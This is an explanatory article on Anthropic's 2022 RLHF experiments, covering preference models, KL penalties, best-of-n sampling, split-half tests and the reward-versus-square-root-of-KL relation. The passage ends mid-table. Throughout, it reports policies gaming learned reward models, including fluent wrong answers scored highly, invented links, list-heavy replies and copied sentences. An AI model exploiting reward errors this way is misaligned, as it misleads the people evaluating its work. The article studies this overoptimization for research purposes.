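# Reward, KL divergence and weekly retraining: what Anthropic's 2022 RLHF experiments found and how the findings have held up

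## How preference models, reinforcement learning and KL divergence fit together

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from those comparisons to score responses roughly as people would, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Developers use RLHF to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers requests.

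*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described how the AI company Anthropic applied RLHF to its own models. The researchers reported three regularities: reward rose roughly with the square root of KL divergence, larger preference models were more robust under optimization, and weekly retraining on fresh comparisons produced better models. Judging these findings requires knowing what reward and KL divergence are and how the researchers computed them.

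### From comparisons to scores

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which one a person preferred. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numerical scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

A preference model (PM) is a language model with an extra output: it reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the PM score. Most papers other than Anthropic's use the name "reward model" for the same thing. One formula connects the scores to human choices. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, then

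P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. It predicts an even split when two responses have equal scores. When one response leads by 1 point, it predicts that people will choose that response 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a 2-point lead and 95% for a 3-point lead. Training adjusts the preference model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the preference model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.05 if that probability was 95% and 3.0 if it was 5%, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

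The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction. A single PM score of 2.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and raw scores from two different preference models can't be meaningfully compared. Bai and colleagues handled this by subtracting from each model's scores that model's average over several thousand held-out samples.

Anthropic also converted preference model (PM) scores to Elo, the chess rating system. Elo uses the same curve with a different unit. A player's expected win fraction is 1 / (1 + 10^(Δ/400)), where Δ is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Matching the two curves gives 400 / ln 10, or about 174, Elo points per PM point. In principle the units are interchangeable, but in Anthropic's charts Elo usually shows crowdworkers' choices and PM scores show the preference model's predictions, so a gap between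 the two plotted lines means the prediction was off.

The conversion assumes that preference gaps add up, which they may not. If people prefer A to B at a rate equivalent to a 2-point gap, and B to C at the same rate, the formula implies that A leads C by 4 points, a 98% win rate. Bai and colleagues expected the real win rate to be lower, even if both 2-point gaps were accurate.

### How far a policy has moved

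Reinforcement learning researchers call the model in training the policy. For any prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response, and KL divergence measures how far training has shifted these probabilities from those of the initial policy. Each response has a ratio, its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the initial policy, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that the trained policy generates.

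Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the initial policy writes each half the time. After training, the policy writes A 90% of the time. The KL divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

KL is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. A policy that has not changed has a KL of 0, and one that always writes A has a KL of ln 2, or 0.693, the maximum in this example. KL is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping the roles of the two policies in the 90% case gives 0.511 instead of 0.368. It also isn't proportional to the shift in probability. Moving A from 50% to 60% gives a KL of 0.020, while moving it from 50% to 70% gives 0.082, about four times as much for twice the shift. The square root of the KL, written d from here on, roughly doubles, from 0.14 to 0.29, so it behaves more like a distance.

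Real text has too many possible responses to list, so researchers estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging their log ratios. Even 10 nats is a large change, because a typical response from the trained policy is then about 22,000 times as probable under that policy as under the initial one.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats KL as a measure of how much optimization has taken place. It gives the example of a procedure that draws responses until one falls in a chosen subset, then keeps that one. The KL is the negative logarithm of the subset's original probability, so it is 6.9 nats if one response in a thousand falls in the subset. It does not depend on whether the responses in the subset are better than the others.

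### The training loop

Anthropic took its procedure from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). Researchers collect comparisons and fit a preference model to them. The policy then writes a response to each prompt, and the preference model's score for that response is used as the reward. Over many thousands of prompts, the policy becomes more likely to write responses with high scores.

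The usual algorithm for this last step is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A separate network, the value function, estimates the score a response will get. PPO raises the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words) if the actual score is higher than the estimate, and lowers them if it is lower. Once a token's probability has moved in the intended direction by more than a set fraction of its value at the start of the batch, 20% in Bai and colleagues' experiments, moving it further does not improve PPO's objective. This limit, called clipping, keeps each update small, but many updates in the same direction can still change the policy a lot.

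To limit the total movement, researchers subtract a penalty from the reward:

total reward = r_PM − λ × KL(policy, initial policy).

The coefficient λ, which OpenAI's papers write as β, sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for this penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few favorite outputs, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their experiments on writing style, it also helped define the task, because people judged only the style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

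In the exact solution to the penalized problem, the policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If A scores 1 point above B in the earlier example of two equally likely responses, the ideal policy with λ = 1 writes A 73% of the time, which is the rate at which people prefer A. With λ = 0.1 it writes A more than 99.99% of the time. Actual training may stop well short of the ideal. In one experiment with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum. Their policy was still clearly below it after 2 million training episodes, and longer training closed most of the gap. So the KL a policy reaches depends on how long it trains as well as on λ. It also depends partly on chance, since runs with the same λ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments, the team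 had λ adjust automatically during training to hit a KL target of 6 or 10 nats.

### Best-of-n sampling

A much simpler procedure also raises the score: draw n responses from the initial policy, score them all and keep the best. This is best-of-n sampling, or rejection sampling in Anthropic's vocabulary. It requires no training of the policy, only n times the writing. In effect it creates a new policy, and that policy has a KL divergence from the initial one which researchers usually compute from a formula:

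KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The formula comes from ranking everything the initial policy might write by score and giving each response a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under this second density. The average of log u there is −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n−1)/n. This gives 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512, so taking eight times as many samples adds only about two nats.

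*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which papers had quoted as exact for years, is an upper bound. The derivation assumes that every draw is a distinct response, which is false for a policy that often produces the same response. The paper's counterexample is again a policy with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only when all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2^n.

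| n | Share of the better response | True KL (nats) | Formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| 64 | almost 100% | 0.69 | 3.17 |

The true value cannot exceed ln 2, while the formula grows without limit. The error can matter for one-word answers, but it is usually negligible for long free-form replies because, as Beirami and colleagues showed, the formula is close whenever n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. They also showed that the best of n responses can beat a single fresh draw at most n/(n+1) of the time, or 80% for n = 4, when both are judged by the score used for selection. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* stresses that whether people would agree with the selection depends on the quality of the scoring model.

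Comparing KL figures from different methods requires care. Stiennon and colleagues found that human judges rated PPO and best-of-n policies with the same average reward about equally, but the PPO policies had moved farther from the starting point in KL. Some of what PPO changes in a policy evidently doesn't raise the score. A smaller problem is that Bai and colleagues, in Anthropic's paper, put best-of-64 at log 64, or about 4.2 nats, which omits the second term of the formula. Including that term gives 3.2 nats.

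### What OpenAI had found by 2020

The two OpenAI papers already contained early versions of Anthropic's questions about whether to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes and what happens when training optimizes too strongly against a fixed reward model.

Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of gathering data, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In the offline version, people judged only text from the initial policy. In the online version, they judged text from the current policy as it trained, and the researchers refitted the reward model 19 times during training. The argument for the online version is that training produces new kinds of text, which a reward model fitted only to the initial policy's text may score inaccurately.

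On the style tasks, 5,000 offline labels did as well as 5,000 online ones. On summarization the online policy won, but it is hard to say how clearly. The paper's introduction gives a 71% preference for the online policy on Reddit posts, while its table of results gives 64%, and 65% on news articles. These figures compare single training runs. In the same table, the Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels loses to the one trained on 30,000 by 60% to 40%. Since more data should not hurt, differences between runs could be about as large as the online advantage. The paper also warns that the gap on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with reference summaries, might be largely noise.

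Collecting data online was also difficult. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and the team often discovered poor labeling only after a run had finished. The labelers had come to favor summaries that copied whole sentences, probably because copying is quick to check, and the online policies learned to copy 71% of their sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it was better to collect a batch of comparisons, fit the reward model, train the policy with the reward model frozen, and then collect another batch from the new policy. Anthropic called its weekly retraining "online", but it has more in common with this batched scheme than with the continuous one.

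Stiennon and colleagues moved to models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and switched to gathering comparisons in batches, collecting about 65,000 on Reddit summaries. They also watched the labelers more closely, and labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Their best-known chart comes from a side experiment in which they trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, for instance, led to policies 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the starting policy. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit users had written.

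Human ratings rose under light optimization. With more optimization they fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. A policy at a KL divergence of 250 nats wrote long, poor, oddly phrased summaries that still conveyed the gist of the post. The chart was strong evidence that this effect, called overoptimization, happens with a learned reward and real human judges. When the team used best-of-n to optimize ROUGE, quality also rose and then fell, but it peaked earlier and at a lower level. This suggested that a better proxy can be optimized further before quality falls, though nobody had yet measured how that limit changed with the size of the reward model.

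They also measured how often the larger reward model agreed with labelers. It agreed 69.7% of the time on summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, and 62.3% of the time on summaries from the policy after training. Agreement among the labelers themselves also fell, from about 71% to about 60%, though the second figure has a wide margin of error. The drop may therefore not come only from the reward model, since people also find it harder to say which summary is better when all of them are fairly good.

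The overoptimization chart was based on one small reward model, and every point on it required new human labor. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization (2022)*, also from OpenAI, later used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people to avoid that labor.

### Anthropic's models and data

Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. They built preference models and policies at every size, which no earlier RLHF study had done on this scale.

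The initial policies were language models that had been through context distillation, a technique for building a prompt's effect into a model. Anthropic had introduced it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The prompt was a long set of sample conversations that made a model behave in a helpful, honest and harmless way. The researchers ran the 52B model with this prompt and recorded the probabilities it gave for each next token, then trained models of all sizes to reproduce those probabilities without it. Every KL figure in the 2022 paper measures distance from one of these context-distilled models.

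The preference models were first trained as ordinary language models, then on ready-made comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally for a single pass on comparisons Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In helpfulness conversations, they picked the more helpful and honest response. In red-teaming conversations, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, so the other response counts as the better one. The researchers dropped comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference.

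| Collection | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled 52B model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Best of n (usually 16) from a context-distilled 52B model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF policies, updated about weekly for some five weeks | 22,000 | none |

The base and rejection-sampling collections together form the static dataset, which most of the paper's experiments use. As the last column shows, all of the fresh comparisons collected for the weekly retraining concerned helpfulness, so they provide no evidence on whether the same routine would make a model more harmless.

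The preference data came from a small group of people. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of it. Anthropic selected workers for the quality of their writing and did not screen them for agreement with anyone. When the researchers checked afterwards, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. OpenAI had reported 77% agreement on short summaries, and some of the gap may be because open-ended conversation is harder to judge. Nearly all the responses in the data came from 52B models. Small policies write rather different text, so the preference models were scoring text less like what they had been trained on.

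For reinforcement learning, the team used 137,000 prompts from the static dataset and 369,000 that a language model wrote to imitate human ones. The policy wrote one response to each prompt, of at most 128 tokens, or 32 in the robustness experiments. The reward was the preference model's score itself. Bai and colleagues wrote that there was "no good reason" for this choice beyond precedent, and suggested that penalizing bad responses more heavily might work better.

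Anthropic's researchers set the KL coefficient λ to 0.001, a fiftieth of the value in OpenAI's main summarization runs. Both projects' scores are log-odds of human preference, so the penalties are comparable. OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended 18 nats from its starting point, for a penalty of 0.9 points. Anthropic's policies typically stayed below 100 nats, and even at 100 the penalty would have been 0.1 points, equivalent to a 52.5% win rate. The researchers thought the penalty probably had little effect for most of training and might be unnecessary. Because it was so weak, how far a policy moved depended mainly on how long it trained, and the researchers could measure reward across a wide range of KL values in a single run.

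## April 2022: testing one preference model with another

With the KL penalty almost at zero, little in Anthropic's setup kept a policy from learning to produce responses that the preference model overrated. Bai and colleagues gave an example of a large error of this kind. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other is fluent and detailed but wrong. It says that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 to win, when the real figures are 538 and 270. Anthropic's preference models scored the wrong reply much higher. This may be because people wrote both replies, while the preference models were trained only on text written by language models. But reinforcement learning also produces text unlike a preference model's training data, and it favors whatever scores highest.

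The most direct check is to have crowdworkers compare copies of the policy saved during training. Anthropic did this for the policies from its weekly retraining. To study many model sizes without new human labeling, the researchers used a second preference model instead of crowdworkers.

### Splitting the comparisons in half

Machine learning researchers routinely hold back part of their data to test a trained model. Bai and colleagues held back enough to train a whole second preference model:

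1. Divide the static dataset, about 140,000 comparisons, into two halves.
2. Fit one preference model, the train PM, to the first half and another, the test PM, to the second half.
3. Train a policy with the train PM's score as its reward.
4. Throughout training, score the policy with the test PM as well. This second score has no effect on the policy.

If the policy improves in ways that people like, both scores should rise together. If it has only learned to exploit quirks of the train PM, the test PM should not reward them, because the test PM was trained on different comparisons.

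The team ran this experiment in two designs, each with policies of all seven sizes. In one, all seven trained against the same 52B train PM. In the other, each policy trained against a train PM of its own size, so the 13M policy had a 13M train PM. Test PMs of all seven sizes then scored every policy, which gave 49 pairings per design. The team limited responses to 32 tokens, or about 25 English words.

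In every case, the train and test scores agreed closely at first and then diverged, with the test PM giving the lower score. In the first run the paper presents, they diverged after about 150,000 training samples. That figure depends on the setup, because a higher learning rate or more passes over each sample would move a policy just as far in fewer samples. The same runs provided the evidence for the square-root relation between reward and KL divergence.

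Bai and colleagues concluded that the policy had been "over-optimized" on the train PM. Later papers usually use that word only for training past the point where true quality stops rising, which the split-half experiment did not show. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) summarized the result by saying that scores improved on both preference models while the gap between them widened. The train PM's scores therefore came to overstate the policy's progress, but the experiment doesn't establish that the policy got worse.

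### Errors that both preference models share

A gap between the two scores is good evidence of a problem, but agreement is weaker evidence that there is no problem, because both preference models may be making the same mistake.

In a simple model, the train PM's score is the sum of a response's true quality, an error that both preference models make, and an error that only the train PM makes. If all three are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a high score raises each part in proportion to its share of the variance. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* derives this result for true quality plus a single source of noise. If quality accounts for half of the variance and each error for a quarter, a policy that gains 2 points on the train PM gains 1.5 points on the test PM and only 1 point in true quality. The gap between the two PM scores is then 0.5 points, although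 the train PM overstates the gain in quality by 1 point. If all the error were shared, the two scores would agree perfectly even if quality had barely improved.

This model doesn't fully match Anthropic's curves. It predicts a gap that grows in proportion to the score from the first sample, but the measured scores stayed close for a long time before separating. Bai and colleagues attributed the late divergence to a lack of comparisons between high-scoring responses, which would leave the preference models with little relevant training data once a policy wrote mostly such responses.

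The two preference models were likely to share errors, because a small group of crowdworkers had produced most of the comparisons and both halves of the data probably reflected many of the same people's habits. Bai and colleagues reported that workers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Both models could learn from these choices to reward invented links, and a policy's growing use of them would then count as an improvement in the split-half experiment. The researchers called the experiments "not conclusive" because the train and test preference models might fail in correlated ways.

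Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pointed to another source of error that Anthropic's two preference models shared. Both had started from language models trained on the same text, so the experiment, they argued, might understate how far the policy had exploited the train PM. To measure the effect of this shared start, they trained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Versions of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each version on helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had published.

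The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. They differed much more when the researchers used them to select responses. When one reward model picked the best of n responses, reward models from the same pretrained version scored its picks clearly higher than reward models from other versions did. This difference remained at the largest size. Two reward models from different versions chose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time.

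These results support the suspicion about Anthropic's experiment, but they don't show how large its bias was, because the Google reward models shared their human comparisons and differed in pretraining, the reverse of Anthropic's. Similar correlations appear in newer systems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two language models used as judges that had the same base model and training procedure but different training seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same collection.

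Even separate pretraining did not remove all the shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on the helpfulness data with five separately pretrained reward models, and with their average. Lists made up about 8% of the responses in the human comparisons and were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning, lists made up roughly half of the policy's responses for three of the five reward models and for the average. A second reward model of this kind would probably also have given the list-heavy responses higher scores.

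Anthropic's limit of 32 tokens, or about 25 words, would have hidden some problems of this type, because a policy can hardly write a list in that space. The limit also left little room to exploit reward models' known bias toward longer responses. Stiennon and colleagues had tested their reward models on summaries that people had edited to improve them. When the edits shortened a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

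Other researchers have since used the split-half idea to measure something more modest. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) defines robustness as how little a model's predictions change when it is trained on a different subset of the data. Two standard preference models trained on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons gave scores that increasingly diverged under best-of-n selection. The divergence was much smaller for a design that scored responses from a few features, with only 14 adjustable coefficients. Such consistency is useful, but it doesn't require good judgment. A scorer that only counted words would be identical for both halves of any dataset and would pass the test perfectly.

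### What size and data add to accuracy

Anthropic's second conclusion from these experiments was that larger preference models are more robust than smaller ones. A simpler question is whether larger ones are more accurate, meaning that they more often give the higher score to the response that a person chose. For preference models trained only on the static helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues fitted this formula:

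accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / (8 × 10⁴)),

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons would thus be right 72% of the time. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms are the likely reading, since its other formulas use "log" in that sense: it gives log 64 as about 4.2, for example. The table shows what the formula implies under both readings.

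| Change | Gain with natural log (percentage points) | Gain with base-10 log (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the parameters | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| From 13M to 52B parameters | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Twice the comparisons | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ten times the comparisons | 3.5 | 1.5 |

If the formula uses natural logarithms, accuracy at 80,000 comparisons rises from about 66% for Anthropic's smallest model to 71.5% for its largest, which is 4,000 times the size. Gaining 5 points would take 28 times as much data or nearly 1,300 times as many parameters. The formula also implies that a preference model fitted to half the data, as in the split-half method, loses about 1 point of accuracy. Whichever base the logarithms use, doubling the data raises accuracy as much as making the model about 4.4 times larger.

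In OpenAI's earlier results, model size mattered more than data. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models on summary comparisons and found that doubling the data added about 1.1 points of accuracy, close to Anthropic's figure, while doubling the model size added about 1.8, over three times what Anthropic found. When Anthropic trained its own preference models on OpenAI's summary data, accuracy changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters instead of following a smooth trend. OpenAI's models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, which spans that change and may explain some of the difference. Bai and colleagues suggested that the jump might be related to the size of the model that wrote the summaries, which had 6 billion parameters. The formula describes one dataset and one family of models, so it shouldn't be treated as a general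 law.

Later evidence on whether larger reward models are more accurate is mixed. *Cheems* (2025) found that accuracy on Chinese preference data rose as reward models grew from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, while *RM-R1* (2025) points to two families of reward models in which versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperform those with 20 or 27 billion.

A reward model's accuracy also doesn't fully predict what happens when a policy trains against it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that more accurate reward models are not necessarily better to train against. A difference of a few points in accuracy is therefore not enough to tell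 whether large preference models are harder to exploit.

### Whether larger preference models are harder to exploit

Bai and colleagues based their claim about robustness partly on how test PMs of different sizes scored the policies after 200,000 training samples. Larger test PMs showed steeper slopes, meaning their scores separated the policies more widely. The researchers took this as a sign that larger preference models are better at distinguishing policies by performance, and therefore more robust.

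The first half of that inference is reasonable, but higher accuracy alone can make the slope steeper. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a calibrated preference model assigns the same confidence to every pair and is right 66% of the time, its scores for the two responses differ by 0.66 points. At 71.5% accuracy, the gap is 0.92 points, almost 40% wider. Anthropic subtracted each model's average score, but this shifts the scores without rescaling them, so the difference remains. One would therefore expect steeper slopes from larger preference models even if they were no harder to exploit.

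The measurement also concerned test PMs, which no policy had been trained against. A preference model might rank policies trained against other preference models well and still have flaws that a policy would learn to exploit if the model's own score were the reward. The slopes are still useful evidence, because the train and test scores had already separated at 200,000 samples in the main run, so the larger test PMs could still distinguish among heavily optimized policies. The slopes can't show whether people would have made the same distinctions.

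Comparing the two designs gives stronger evidence. In one, policies that trained against small preference models of their own size eventually performed poorly according to a 52B preference model. The cause is unclear from that design alone, because the policy and the train PM shrink together. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* notes this difference from its own experiments, which kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied only the reward model. In Anthropic's other design, policies of every size trained against a 52B preference model. Comparing the 13M policies from the two designs, for example, holds policy size fixed and changes only the train PM.

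The poor results also appeared only after some training. If the preference model were merely inaccurate, the policy would probably have learned less from the start. The delay fits better with a policy that learns something useful at first and then exploits the preference model's errors.

This comparison has two weaknesses. The scoring preference model had 52 billion parameters, like the train PM in the design that came out ahead, and the Google results suggest that reward models with a common origin overrate each other's choices. Some of that design's advantage may therefore come from errors the two models share. The small policies were also hard to train, and the researchers stopped some runs early because of instability. The evidence favors larger preference models, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit people would notice.

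Across different families of models, a larger size doesn't guarantee robustness either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of responses, one good and one altered to exploit common weaknesses. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than others with 3 and 8 billion. Those models also differed in their training, whereas Anthropic used the same recipe for its preference models at every size.

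### Calibration and the highest scores

Bai and colleagues also linked robustness to calibration, meaning how accurate a model's predicted probabilities are. To have enough data to check calibration, they trained preference models on 65% of the static comparisons and tested them on the remaining 35%. The models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and red-teaming data were slightly underconfident, so people agreed with them a little more often than their scores predicted.

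Good calibration makes a preference model's score meaningful as a reward, because a given gain in score should correspond to a predictable rate of human preference. Bai and colleagues limited this claim to responses like those in the training data and to scores within the range they had tested. Even within those limits, a well-calibrated model can still be poor at telling better responses from worse ones. A model that gave every response the same score would predict an even split for every pair, and those predictions would be perfectly calibrated if the responses in each pair were in random order.

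The split-half experiment also shows that calibration on ordinary data guarantees little. Its preference models were trained on the static dataset, the same mixture that produced slight underconfidence on held-out comparisons. Yet once a policy had trained against the train PM for long enough, the train PM's scores were too high judged by the test PM's, an error in the opposite direction from the one on ordinary pairs.

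The researchers also measured accuracy on high-scoring responses, which matter most late in training. They kept only comparisons in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They gave three reasons: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the dataset contained few of them to learn from, and two high-scoring responses will usually have similar scores.

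The last of these would lower accuracy even for an ideal preference model. If the typical score difference between two responses shrinks from 1 point to 0.5, the expected accuracy of a perfectly calibrated model falls from 73% to 62%. To tell whether the model itself gets worse at high scores, one would have to compare high-scoring and low-scoring pairs with the same difference in score. Falling accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of such a decline, although it does mean that the scores are less useful for predicting which of two good responses people will choose.

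Bai and colleagues expected diminishing returns from further training once a policy reached high scores, which they saw as a reason to collect new comparisons from improved policies. A later theoretical paper, *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also located the problem at high scores, tracing overoptimization to reward models that cannot reliably separate excellent responses from merely great ones. The initial policy rarely produces excellent responses. Stronger models can produce them more easily, but the team found that simply training the reward model on those responses makes it wrong for the policy it is supposed to improve.

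## April 2022: reward rises with the square root of KL divergence

Bai and colleagues also plotted each policy's PM score in the split-half runs against d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. For much of training the points lay close to a straight line, which they called "quite striking". On such a line, a policy's gain in score at 16 nats is twice its gain at 4 nats, and its gain at 36 nats is three times its gain at 4.

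### What the researchers plotted

The researchers estimated the KL divergence from the responses the policy generated during training. They plotted the average PM score on the vertical axis, and each training run appeared as a curve that began at d = 0 and moved right as the policy changed.

The same results would look like diminishing returns if plotted against KL itself, because the first 4 nats bring as much reward as the next 12. Anthropic's policies typically moved at most about 100 nats. On the square-root axis, a run that reaches 100 nats ends at d = 10, and its first 25 nats take up half the axis.

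Bai and colleagues wrote in their list of contributions that the linear relationship held for much of RLHF training, but in a chart caption they limited it to the early phase and added that they saw it in all their runs. They reported no fitted slope or measure of fit, so the evidence is how the plotted curves look.

The curves were straightest when policies of all seven sizes trained against the same 52B preference model. They were also roughly parallel, so small and large policies gained about the same amount of score for a given d, whatever their starting scores.

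The linear relationship held less well when each policy trained against a preference model of its own size. Policies trained against small preference models kept moving away from the initial policy even as their scores from a 52B preference model became poor. Smaller policies were also less stable, which the researchers attributed to the preference models' unfamiliarity with the text those policies wrote. The researchers cut some runs short before it was clear whether their curves would bend, so the charts may look tidier than they would with complete runs.

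The line describes a preference model's score, not quality itself. Late in training, the train and test PMs gave the same policy different scores at the same d, so at most one score could still have been on the original line.

### Why a small change gives a square root

Bai and colleagues' explanation compares how KL and reward behave when a policy has changed only slightly. KL is zero when the new policy is identical to the initial one and can't be negative, so it starts at a minimum and at first grows with the square of the change. Nobody had optimized the initial policy for the PM score, so there is no reason for reward to start at a minimum or maximum, and it at first changes in direct proportion to the change in the policy.

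The algebra is short. Let ε be the fraction by which training raises or lowers the probability of a response, so that ε = 0.1 means 10% more likely. Let r be the response's score, and take all averages over the initial policy's responses. Then

reward gain = average of ε·r

KL = average of (1 + ε)·ln(1 + ε) ≈ average of ε + ½ · average of ε².

The average of ε is zero because the probabilities must still sum to 1. That leaves half the average of ε². Doubling every ε doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the KL, so the gain is proportional to the square root of the KL.

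The curvature of KL at the starting point is called the Fisher information, which Princeton's *Fisher information* defines as the second derivative of KL where the two distributions match. This second derivative is the same whichever policy comes first, so KL is nearly symmetric for small changes. For example, moving one of two equally likely responses to 60% gives 0.0201 nats in one direction and 0.0204 in the other.

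This argument holds only if the changes to the policy are small enough for the higher powers of ε to be negligible. Training must also keep moving the policy in about the same direction, so that later changes are larger versions of the early ones. If the direction changes, the slope can change too.

OpenAI's later experiments offer some evidence that policies move in a consistent direction during training. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* reports that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance d grew at a roughly steady rate. If a policy wandered at random, KL would tend to grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Anthropic's KL penalty was close to zero, so its policies may well have moved in the same steady way. In that case, reward that rose linearly with d would also have risen almost linearly with training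 time.

### An example with two responses

Suppose again that the initial policy writes responses A and B equally often, and that A earns 1 point and B earns 0. The average reward starts at 0.5. If training raises A's share to 0.5 + δ, the average reward rises by δ, while the KL is 2δ² plus much smaller terms. The gain should therefore be close to d/√2, or 0.707 points per unit of d.

| Share of A | Gain in reward | KL (nats) | d | Gain per unit of d |
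|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.142 | 0.705 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.287 | 0.697 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.368 | 0.607 | 0.659 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.833 | 0.601 |

The relation holds roughly even for large changes in the policy. At a 90% share, the gain is only 7% below what the initial slope predicts, and it is 15% below when the policy has stopped writing B altogether.

However, the example is favorable because the two responses start out equally likely. If A starts at 1% instead, the curve bends upward the whole way. The initial slope is 0.14 points per unit of d. By the time A's share reaches 10%, the policy has gained 0.09 points at d = 0.38, an average of 0.24 per unit. The average rises to 0.39 when A's share is 50% and to 0.46 at 90%, more than three times the initial slope.

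The algebra therefore does not guarantee a straight line over a long stretch of training. The shape also depends on how the preference model's scores are distributed over the initial policy's responses. If a rare response scores far above the rest, the curve is not straight.

### Whether the change was really small

Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that most of RLHF training stays within the range where the small-change approximation works. Their KL figures cast doubt on this, because the algebra above requires ε to be well below 1, and even at 10 nats a typical response has become thousands of times as probable.

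A possible answer is that a response has many tokens, each of which may have changed only a little. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithms add, and the KL for the whole response is the sum of the KL at each token. Some papers report the smaller, per-token figure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), for example, defines KL between policies one action at a time, averaged over the situations that the trained policy reaches. For a language model, an action is usually a token.

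Anthropic limited responses to 32 or 128 tokens, depending on the experiment. Dividing the total KL by the limit gives the lowest possible average KL per token for responses within that limit, since shorter responses would have more KL per token. The table also shows the typical ratio between a token's probabilities under the trained and initial policies.

| KL for the whole response | Per token, 32 tokens | Typical ratio | Per token, 128 tokens | Typical ratio |
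|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 0.31 | 1.4 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
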